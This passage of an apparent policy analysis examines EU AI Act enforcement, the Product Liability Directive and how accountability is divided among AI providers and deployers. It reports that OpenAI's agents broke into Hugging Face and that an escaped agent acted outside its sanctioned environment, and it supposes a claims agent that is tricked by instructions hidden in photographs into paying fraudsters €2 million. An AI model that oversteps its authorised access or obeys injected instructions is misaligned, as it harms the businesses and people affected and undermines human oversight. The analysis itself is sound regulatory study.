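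Banking rules show how a legislator could go further. International guidelines for banks, such as those in the Bank for International Settlements' *Corporate governance* (2026), set out the roles of boards, senior managers and control functions, as Commitment 8 does, but they also cover pay. The United Kingdom has added personal liability for senior bank managers. Since 2016, its regulators have approved these managers individually, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban that manager, provided they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

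TSB's case resembles the problems AI providers face. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new IT system built by a supplier, and many could not get into their accounts. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and in 2023 one of them also fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure the supplier was ready. The regulators have also used the regime to protect whistleblowers. In 2018 they fined the chief executive of Barclays about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter.

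A similar rule for AI would give the risk officer in the release example more influence. The head of product could still overrule him, but she would want a good reason on file in case a regulator asked for it. The EU has already accepted the principle in cybersecurity, where the NIS2 directive requires member states to ensure that the management of important companies can be held liable for failures of risk management.

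One objection to fining executives personally is that those who fear a fine may collect signatures from subordinates to protect themselves, or avoid the ownership role. Another is that "reasonable steps" is less clearly defined for AI than for banking, where supervisors and courts have had a long time to work out what it means. AI companies still disagree about how to test for manipulation. The Commission's checklist might eventually help define what a careful executive does, but legislators would have to create the penalty, because a voluntary code cannot.

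## Who enforces these duties, and who pays when harm occurs?

The Commission can fine a provider that breaches Article 55, even if nobody was harmed. None of that money goes to people harmed by the provider's model, who have to sue for compensation under separate liability laws. Under those laws, a provider is sometimes liable even if it broke no rule.

### What the Commission can do

The AI Office has "sole authority" to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A national regulator cannot fine a provider for breaching Article 55, but it can ask the Commission to use its powers.

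The formal enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". It says the AI Office may turn to formal powers where these dialogues are not sufficient.

The European Commission's mildest formal step is to request information. Under *Article 91*, it can ask for the documents a provider must keep and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. A provider may let its lawyers answer, but it remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

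The AI Office can test the model itself if the provider's answers are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may also ask for the model's weights and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. The evaluators whom providers hire under the Code have no such right to the weights.

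The Commission can then demand changes. The European Commission's text of *Article 93* lists three kinds of measures it may "request":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
- safeguards against a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

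A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine, so the request is effectively an order. The provider can also offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding in exchange for closing the matter.

Oddly, the first item in Article 93's list of powers leaves out Article 55. If a provider fails to report a serious incident, the Commission can fine it but has no clear power under Article 93 to order the report. If the provider's safeguards are weak, the Commission has to evaluate the model before it can demand better ones. It could restrict the model instead, but that would often be out of proportion to the fault.

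The Commission's procedural rules let it act faster in emergencies. If it initially finds that a provider has probably broken the Act, and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. Articles 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission has used its own rules of procedure to give itself a power that legislators never granted.

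A recall would also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. If the Commission made a provider withdraw the model in the hospital example, the software firm's program would stop working until the firm found and tested a replacement. This is a good reason to keep recalls for extreme cases, and it makes them harder to use against providers with many customers.

### How large are the fines?

Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum would still be €15 million, though the fine must be proportionate.

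The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently breached its duties, ignored or misled the Commission, refused a requested measure, or denied access to the model. It must consider commitments made under the Code when setting the amount, so signing the Code may reduce a fine.

Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.

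Fines may also be harder to impose for conduct before August 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks before Article 101's fines began to apply, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits penalties heavier than those that applied at the time of the offence. OpenAI could use this to contest a fine for what it did in July, but not a fine for any breach that continued into August.

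### Who can start a case?

The AI Office can act on its own initiative, and it has opened several channels for information from others.

| Who | Channel | Can it concern Article 55? | Can the sender stay anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream provider | Complaint under Article 89(2) | Yes | No |
| Scientific panel | Qualified alert | Yes | No |
| Staff and others with a professional link to the provider | Whistleblower tool | Yes | Yes |
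| Anyone else, including deployers and patients | Public complaint tool | No | No |

Article 89 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) gives downstream providers a right to complain. They must describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why they think the model's provider broke them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) adds that they must show that they are downstream providers. The procedural rules don't oblige the Commission to open proceedings in response to a complaint, but if it does, it must hear the complainant before closing them.

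Few firms may want to use this right, because a software firm's product depends on the model and its complaint may contain details that only one customer could know. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a provider that later sees the facts of the case may well guess who complained.

The scientific panel, which has no such commercial worries, can also raise concerns. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the rule that an alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members. The European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel* page gives their number as 60, so at least 31 must agree. This protects providers from alerts based on one scientist's suspicion,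 but it may be slow if a model is already causing harm. After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to.

Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can all use the whistleblower tool (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, they can answer the AI Office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.

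The public is worse off, because the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. It accepts complaints only about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these are mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into very large online platforms. Someone could use the tool to complain that ChatGPT had posed as a human, but not that OpenAI had assessed its model's risks badly.

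The hospital in the earlier example is a deployer, not a downstream provider, so it has no formal right to complain under Article 89. The public tool does not cover its concern about the model either. The hospital can still write to the AI Office, but it has no right to a hearing. This is a strange result, because the hospital is the organisation most likely to see patients come to harm.

### The first requests for information

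The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They went to more than 30 providers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. That is at least twice as many companies as the Code's chairs expected to have systemic-risk models, so many recipients probably make only ordinary general-purpose models.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the recipients (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). MLex later reported that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to an interview in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Meta's inclusion shows that a company cannot avoid the AI Office's questions by refusing to sign the Code.

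Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative. He reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready, and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply with it.

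Each request was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, companies may ignore a "simple" request and can be fined only if they give a misleading answer. Article 101 of the AI Act has no such exception, so a provider that relied on the title and did not reply could be fined.

The Commission's tone has sharpened since then. On 1 September, Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Ten days later, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and said recalls were possible in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).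 But it has apparently not yet opened a formal investigation.

A staff shortage may explain part of the delay. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36. Agence Europe's slightly higher figure probably refers to the same team. The unit has about one person for each of the more than 30 sets of answers it must check, and the same people may also have to run evaluations and follow up on incidents.

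Outside experts can help the AI Office, which has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser. But when it chooses experts for an evaluation, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. The field is small, so many of the best-qualified people will have had such contracts.

The AI Office can have an effect without investigating every provider. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's choices in the first months will determine whether providers treat the Code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture. One thorough case against a large provider would probably do more for the Code's standing than many exchanges of letters, but it would also tie up much of the unit.

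### Two liability directives, one withdrawn

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

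The other reform survived. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states have to write it into national law by the same day. (The original text covered only products marketed *after* 9 December, while the old law covered those marketed before it. A correction in May 2026 closed this one-day gap.)

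Under this directive, victims must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company can therefore be liable even if it followed the Code and tested carefully.

The 1985 law did not mention software, and lawyers argued for decades over whether software counted as a product. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles this in its recitals, which cover software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive does not name general-purpose models, but its term "component" includes intangible items and digital services without which a product cannot perform one of its functions. A model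 inside a product therefore almost certainly counts as a component, even if the product reaches it through an API.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects. Courts will have to decide whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away a model's weights while earning money from related services.

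Models released before 9 December, including every model on sale today, mostly remain under the old law. But if an update substantially modifies a product, the directive treats the result as a new product from that moment. Since providers update their models often, the new rules may apply to many existing ones fairly soon.

### A defective model and a €3 million bill

Suppose a German firm starts selling a home battery controller in 2027 that contains an American company's general-purpose AI model. The model misclassifies a temperature warning as an instruction to keep charging. Several batteries catch fire, injuring four people and destroying their homes. Medical costs, lost wages and destroyed property total €3 million. This excludes the controllers, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover damage to the defective product.

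The victims can sue the German firm, which is liable for a defective component that it chose to build in. They can also sue the American company that manufactured the component and, because that company is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires foreign model providers to appoint a representative, and that representative seems to fit the directive's definition of an authorised representative. If so, a small compliance firm in Dublin or Vienna could face a claim for the whole €3 million. The shop that sold the controllers is liable only if the victims cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the shop does not name either such a company or its own supplier within a month of their request.

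Liability is joint and several, so the victims can claim the full amount from any one of the liable companies, but cannot collect it twice. They will probably choose the German firm because it is nearby and works in their language. They then don't have to know whether the model or the firm's own code caused the harm. This may be the directive's greatest benefit for people harmed by a product with many makers.

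The victims should also be able to prove their case without explaining how a neural network works. A court can order the firm to disclose its logs, and must presume a defect if the firm refuses or if the controller obviously malfunctioned in normal use. In technically complex cases, a court must also presume the defect or the causal link if the victims show that it is likely but face excessive difficulties in proving it.

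The American company escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the controller's design or from the firm's instructions. Either company escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict or exclude this defence. If the maker can still update the product, this test also covers knowledge that emerges while the maker keeps control. A provider that failed to correct the fault before the fires could not rely on what was known in 2027 if researchers had described the fault in 2028.

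If the German firm pays the €3 million, the directive lets it seek money from the other liable companies. National law and, to a large extent, the companies' contract determine how much each company owes.

| Situation | German firm bears | Model provider bears |
|---|---|---|
| A court assigns 70% to the provider and 30% to the firm, which had left out a temperature cut-off | €0.9 million | €2.1 million |
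| Same shares, but the contract caps the provider's liability to the firm at €500,000 | €2.5 million | €0.5 million |
| The provider is a small enterprise and the firm has waived its claims against it | €3 million | Nothing |
| The provider proves that the fault lay in the firm's design | €3 million | Nothing |

The cap in the second row does not bind the victims, who could still sue the provider for the full €3 million, because no contract or national law may limit a company's liability to an injured person. But if the firm has already paid them, only the contract matters, and a large model provider will often be able to dictate its terms. The third row reflects a special rule for software makers that, together with their partner and linked companies, have fewer than 50 employees and modest finances. It could help a start-up, but not the large providers that dominate this market.

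### When a third company has changed the model

Suppose another company had fine-tuned the model on battery manuals before the German firm bought it, and this training introduced the fault. If the training used 10^22 operations, it would be far below the Commission's one-third threshold, and the company would have no duties under Article 55. But liability under the Product Liability Directive does not depend on computing power. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it is liable as a manufacturer, so the victims could claim the full €3 million from the company that fine-tuned the model.

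Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. This test is closer to what matters than a count of operations, but the condition about foresight could create a loophole. A careful provider will record in its risk assessment that someone may remove the safeguards. A company that later removes them could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. Courts should reject this argument, since foreseeing an abuse is not the same as accepting it, but the wording does not clearly rule it out.

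A modifier can also avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product it did not affect. This defence suits a car with a new engine and faulty original brakes, but it fits a model badly because fine-tuning can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the new training data. The modifier would have to test an unaltered copy of the original model to show that it made the same mistake.

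The hospital in the earlier example would normally not be liable under the directive, which lists deployers as liable parties only if they develop a product for their own use. A patient who blames a careless doctor would have to rely on national law, under which liability usually depends on whether the doctor was at fault.

### The harms nobody has to pay for

The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used even partly for such purposes. Its recitals state that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves lead to liability under the directive.

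This excludes much of what the AI Act calls systemic risk. If a cyberattack carried out with a model's help shut down a hundred companies for a week, none could claim their losses under the directive. They would have to sue under a contract or national law, and usually prove fault. A job applicant rejected by a biased model would have to rely on anti-discrimination or data protection law. If someone used a model to manipulate an election, hardly anyone could show personal damage, so a fine from the Commission might be the only financial consequence for the provider.

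Even for covered harms, compensation can be hard to obtain. The relatives of people killed in a biological attack have a claim in principle, and the attacker's guilt does not reduce the provider's liability if a defect in the model also contributed. But the relatives would have to prove, or persuade a court to presume, that the model was defective and helped cause the attack. The damages from such an attack could also exceed the provider's assets. The directive doesn't require companies to carry insurance, and it allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies.

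Harm caused during testing is another gap in liability. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. This defence might succeed for a company whose unreleased prototype escaped from a laboratory in California and destroyed a European family's files.

The Commission's work can help victims in cases the directive covers. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider any recall or other intervention by an authority, although such an intervention does not create a presumption of defectiveness. The court must presume that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. It is doubtful whether a breach of Article 55 would trigger that presumption, since most of the article regulates the provider's conduct rather than the safety of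 a particular product.

### The debate over new liability rules

The incidents of summer 2026 revived the argument over liability. MEP Brando Benifei, who wants a renewed European approach, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawn directive and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the value chain in his interview with Jahangir. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told the same programme that several MEPs, including Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law that leave people and European businesses without full protection when large companies' experiments cause harm. Voss has also criticised the Commission for enforcing the AI Act too weakly.

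Virkkunen disagrees. At an AI summit in Dublin in October, she repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

She may be right about preventing harm, where the Commission has hardly begun to use its powers. But the AI Act does not compensate anyone. A business that loses money because of an escaped agent receives nothing from a fine and cannot use the Product Liability Directive either. Her best argument is that national laws already allow such a business to sue for negligence, and that legislators should see how the new directive works before adding to it. The business would still have to prove what went wrong inside a foreign company's laboratory, under rules that vary across 27 countries.

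Reviving the 2022 proposal would fill only part of the gap that the members of parliament have identified. Its rules on disclosing evidence applied to high-risk systems, which do not include an agent in a hacking test. For other systems, courts could have presumed a causal link only if it would have been excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. A law written for the incidents of 2026 would need to let businesses obtain evidence about any general-purpose model, including unreleased ones. It would also need to settle whether businesses must prove negligence when an agent breaks into their systems during a test.

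## Does sharing responsibility weaken accountability?

Regulators and courts can punish a company only if they can link it to the harm, and this gets harder as more people contribute. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. AI models also pass through many organisations, and the EU's rules encourage still more to help manage the risks, which might give each of them someone else to blame.

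### The problem of many hands

People usually respond to the problem by blaming either the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson rejected both and preferred to ask whether each individual helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) defends this test against two excuses that also come up with AI. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if the harm would have depended on it had nobody else done enough to produce the harm. AI companies come close to this excuse when they justify weaker safeguards by pointing to what competitors have already released.

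The other excuse is ignorance, which Thompson accepts only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Ignorance doesn't excuse an oil executive who should have known that drilling crews under pressure to finish quickly were likely to skip safety checks. He doesn't need to have foreseen which crew would skip which check. By the same standard, a model provider should expect some customers to let agents make payments without approval, even if it doesn't know which customers do.

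Thompson concedes that the harm can still far exceed the combined faults of everyone involved. He therefore proposes naming overseers in advance, who must watch for weaknesses in an organisation's structure and correct them or recommend changes, so that it is clear whom to blame if they fail. He admits that this involves more people, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities". Overseers should be both independent and well informed, but the people who know an organisation best usually have close ties to it. Commitment 8 of the Code applies a similar idea inside each company. For the whole value chain, the nearest equivalent is the AI Office, which is independent of the providers but gets much of its information from them.

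The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, poor testing and a slow response to the early accidents all contributed. Computer-related disasters seldom result from a single error, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Nissenbaum described three further barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as unavoidable, they blame the computer, and software companies own their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

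*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) argues that any scheme of accountability has to specify who must answer, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The person who must answer need not have caused the harm. Lawmakers may choose someone who can afford to pay or can explain what happened. The EU can therefore make a model's provider answer to the AI Office for systemic risk even when it is hard to say who was to blame.

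### When the hands belong to different companies

Thompson's officials worked for the same government, whereas *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) examines services that several companies run together over the internet. Each company controls its own part and may know little about companies one or two steps away in the chain. The chain can also change from one use to the next. For example, when a camera system detects a face, it may call on a second company's service to identify the person and a third company's to raise an alarm. It may be clear only afterwards which companies were involved.

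Cobbe and colleagues conclude that typically nobody has overall control of such a chain. They accept that one organisation may sometimes be the right one to hold to account, but find it much harder to identify which. A reviewer on the legal website Jotwell goes further, writing that often no single entity can legitimately be held accountable.

The companies in a chain also depend on each other unequally. A large AI provider depends very little on any one customer, but the customer may depend on the provider for its entire product. Faults also spread downstream. If a face recognition service works badly for some groups, every application built on it inherits the problem, and their developers may be unable to find the cause. These findings support holding the largest providers responsible, but the lack of overall control is a reason to spread responsibility more widely.

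EU data protection law already divides responsibility among organisations. Cobbe and colleagues describe how the EU's Court of Justice has held several organisations responsible for one chain of data processing, typically each for the steps it influences. In 2019, the court ruled that Fashion ID, an online clothes shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its website, was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data later. The court could divide responsibility this way because the steps were separable. That would be harder if an AI agent paid a false invoice, because the model's error and the builder's decision to let the agent make payments would both contribute to the same act.

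### Who should have the duties?

The EU holds providers responsible for systemic risk. It insists that the AI Act is strong enough because the law forces companies to assess and mitigate risks under threat of fines or bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). The best argument for concentrating duties on providers is that only they can change a model for all its users at once. There are also few of them, so the AI Office can supervise them more easily than thousands of software firms. And a company that holds a duty alone cannot claim that the duty was someone else's. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) cites a Berkeley risk-management profile, which holds that only the original developers can meaningfully implement many of the necessary controls. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a civil society group, took a similar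 position on the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that the Act must also cover a developer's escaped experiments.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues instead that responsibility should depend on what each actor contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. A company in the supply chain may not realise that it has created a risk, or may keep what it knows confidential. Sometimes the risk arises only when several companies' technologies interact, and the paper considers it incoherent to hold one of them responsible for the whole outcome. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, starts from the similar premise that each actor in the chain is responsible for some aspects of an AI system. This view is most convincing for AI agents, because their builders control the agents' permissions.

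The United States goes further in this direction. Teichmann observes that American law places the main legal responsibility on deployers, such as employers and banks, which then use contracts to demand audits, documentation and compensation from their AI suppliers. A large bank can negotiate such terms, but Cobbe and colleagues found that AI services generally offered smaller customers only standard contracts. A small firm may therefore be left with a risk that it can't control or pass back to its supplier.

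Critics can also reasonably say that AI companies are helping to set the standards by which the Commission will judge them. The companies commented on drafts of the Code, discuss its application in the Signatory Taskforce and write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Carey and Martino Lena both make versions of this criticism, and Cobbe and colleagues argue more generally that large providers use technology and law to increase their control while limiting their legal accountability.

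The criticism is more convincing for the criteria that companies set themselves for acceptable risk than for the Code as a whole. Independent experts led the Code's drafting, and the objections from Meta and xAI suggest that companies did not get everything they wanted.

Two groups that advise the Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, have proposed measures that would help here. Their joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on 16 November 2026, advises the EU to enforce the AI Act effectively and not to weaken existing law. It also recommends that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it, and learn from incidents and near misses. It calls for stronger testing and human oversight of deployments that are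 highly autonomous or hard to reverse. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the Commission's news page called a joint statement by these groups an unusual step.

Independent evaluation would let the AI Office check a provider's claims against evidence that the provider did not produce, but the Commission does not have to follow the advice.

Most of these arguments come from scholars and advisers. According to Teichmann, the industry groups BusinessEurope and DigitalEurope have called for enforcement to be delayed until there are enough standards and guidance. Companies could make that demand no matter who had the duties, so it doesn't commit the groups to any of these views. OpenAI's reminder that customers are responsible for their own legal obligations doesn't commit it to any of them either, because it only states the law.

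### When Teichmann's four principles conflict

Teichmann proposes four principles for dividing duties along the value chain:

- **control:** the more an actor controls how an AI system is designed or works, the greater its responsibility;
- **foreseeability:** a duty should go to whoever can reasonably foresee and prevent the harm;
- **benefit:** those who profit from AI should bear a matching share of responsibility, as in the rule that the polluter pays;
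- **capability:** duties should reflect each actor's expertise, resources and technical access.

He thinks that together they give every actor tasks it can carry out and stop anyone from escaping responsibility by blaming others. They often do agree. A hospital, for example, controls how its doctors use a diagnostic program, can foresee that they may trust it too much, benefits from using it and can train them.

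Sharing responsibility and holding someone accountable can also conflict. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a powerful model for free. A car insurer downloads the model and builds an agent that reads claims and pays the small ones automatically. Fraudsters hide instructions for the agent in photographs of damaged cars, and it pays out €2 million before anyone notices.

The insurer had control, because it ran the model on its own computers and decided what the agent could pay. It also got most of the benefit, since it saved on salaries while the provider earned nothing from the download. But the provider was better able to train the model to ignore hidden instructions. Foreseeability applies to both companies, because the provider should have known such tricks were possible and the insurer knew its agent would read photographs from strangers.

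For doubtful cases, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and can fix it. This test works fairly well for assigning tasks. The provider should train the model to resist hidden instructions, and the insurer should limit automatic payments and check a sample of them. But if both neglected their tasks, the test does not settle how to divide the €2 million. The benefit principle points to the insurer bearing more of it, and the capability principle to the provider.

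The Act is inconsistent about control. Teichmann attributes its lighter rules for open-source models to their providers' loss of control over how people use them. Providers of open-source models with systemic risk lose control in the same way but do not get this relief. Their stricter treatment can be defended, because they had full control when they decided to publish, and the possible harm is greater.

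### An illustration of the incentive problem

Dividing a loss between companies can also leave each with too little reason to prevent it.

Suppose an AI agent could cause €100 million of harm. The model's provider can reduce the probability by 10 percentage points if it spends €8 million on retraining. The deployer can reduce it by another 10 points if it spends €6 million on staff to check the agent's work. Each measure lowers the expected loss by €10 million, so both are worth the money. Together they would cost €14 million and lower the expected loss by €20 million.

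If each company bears half of any loss, the provider saves only €5 million by retraining the model, because the deployer gets the other half of the benefit. Retraining costs €8 million, so the provider won't do it. The deployer also saves only €5 million from its own measure, which costs €6 million, so it won't act either. Yet taking both measures would leave the two companies €6 million better off in total.

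No split of a single loss can lead both companies to act. The provider will act only if it bears more than 80% of the loss, and the deployer only if it bears more than 60%, but these shares add up to 140%.

The economist Bengt Holmstrom analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) sets out the basic version, in which members can observe the team's total output but not how hard the others work. Each member bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of what it produces, so each is tempted to rely on the others. Holmstrom's remedy is an outsider who runs a scheme that does not "balance the budget", meaning that the members' rewards or penalties need not add up to the team's actual result. In the AI example, each company might have to pay €100 million after an accident, one to the victims and the other to the state. Each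 would then save €10 million by taking care, so both would act. This rule would be harsh, but a fine on top of compensation has a similar effect.

If the provider is liable for the whole loss, it retrains the model, because doing so now saves it €10 million. The deployer bears none of the loss, so it does not hire the staff. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, discuss when naming one responsible person can solve a free-rider problem, but here making the provider solely responsible solves only half of the problem. The provider could solve the other half by paying the deployer €6 million to check the agent, since this would save the provider another €10 million. However, it would have to know who the deployer was and be able to verify the checks, which it often could not do with a downloaded model.

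Under joint and several liability, a company that has paid the victims could also recover money from the other according to fault. Suppose the court makes a careless company bear the whole loss if the other was careful, and otherwise splits the loss equally. If neither company acts, the probability of harm is 30%. If only the deployer acts, the probability is 20% and the provider faces an expected loss of €20 million. If the provider acts too, the probability falls to 10%. The provider's half of the expected loss is then €5 million, and the cost of retraining brings its total to €13 million. The provider is therefore better off acting, and so is the deployer. Each would also act if it expected the other to be careless.

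Even if courts split the loss equally whenever they cannot tell who was careless, the provider will still act as long as courts identify the careless company in more than 30% of the cases where only one company was careless. The deployer will act if they do so in more than 10% of those cases. This is a good argument for keeping logs and giving courts access to them.

Finally, the law can impose a duty of conduct, which applies before any harm occurs. If each company still bears half the loss, an expected fine of just over €3 million would make the provider retrain the model. If the regulator catches one breach in four, the actual fine must exceed €12 million, and the Act allows fines that large. The deployer would need to face an expected fine of just over €1 million, but Article 55 places no duty on deployers.

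| Rule in the example | Does the provider act? | Does the deployer act? | Expected saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bears half the loss | No | No | €0 |
| The provider bears the whole loss | Yes | No | €2 million |
| The provider bears the whole loss and pays the deployer to act | Yes | Yes | €6 million |
| A careless company bears the loss if the other was careful | Yes | Yes | €6 million |
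| Equal split, with a duty and fines for the provider only | Yes | No | €2 million |
| Equal split, with duties and fines for both | Yes | Yes | €6 million |

The example leaves out legal costs and assumes only one deployer. If ten deployers each faced the same risk and one round of retraining protected them all, the provider would save €50 million even with an equal split. That would be reason enough for it to act, but each deployer would still have to spend €6 million to save €5 million. For widely used models, then, splitting losses is more likely to discourage checks by deployers than improvements to the model. The provider may still do too little if victims cannot claim most of their losses from anyone.

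### Sharing tasks, information and blame

"Sharing responsibility" can mean dividing the work, exchanging information or dividing the blame. These have different effects on accountability, and the EU's rules treat them differently.

The Code mainly shares out tasks and leaves the provider's legal duties unchanged. Dividing the work can still weaken accountability in practice, because the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. A provider that relied on a respected evaluator's mistaken result can argue more convincingly that it was not negligent.

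The rules require much more information to flow downstream than back to the provider. Better information generally strengthens accountability, because a company that has received a warning can't plead ignorance. But that also gives companies a reason not to ask. The Code's reporting deadlines give them another, because they begin only when a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. The AI Office could use Thompson's distinction to reject ignorance as an excuse when a provider had chosen or negligently allowed it.

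Teichmann proposes that the AI Office publish standard contract terms for providers and downstream companies. Providers would have to warn customers about newly discovered risks, and both sides would have to help correct them. He also wants providers of systemic-risk models to track significant downstream uses so they can issue warnings quickly, much as manufacturers do in a product recall. Standard terms would particularly help small firms that cannot negotiate their own. They would be more useful if they also required customers to report problems to the provider.

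Article 55 does not divide blame among companies, and the Product Liability Directive lets them split the cost of compensation without delaying payment to victims. The EU has therefore avoided the usual many-hands problem for systemic risk, in which nobody is held accountable. Its rules are more likely to hold the provider accountable for something that only a downstream company could have known about or prevented, while that company has no obligations under the Act.

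Sharing information and assigning blame can also interfere with each other. People speak more openly to investigators who promise not to blame them, and the Code encourages openness by stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Thompson gives the example of the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which interviewed hundreds of people but deliberately declined to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that naming them would have broken up the commission. Thompson understands the political reasons but thinks that such an account is a poor guide for later decision-makers, because it does not separate faulty structures from personal mistakes. AI incident reporting could avoid this problem if companies reported the facts quickly without admitting fault, and the later analysis of causes identified which company's decision had failed.

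### What would settle the disagreement?

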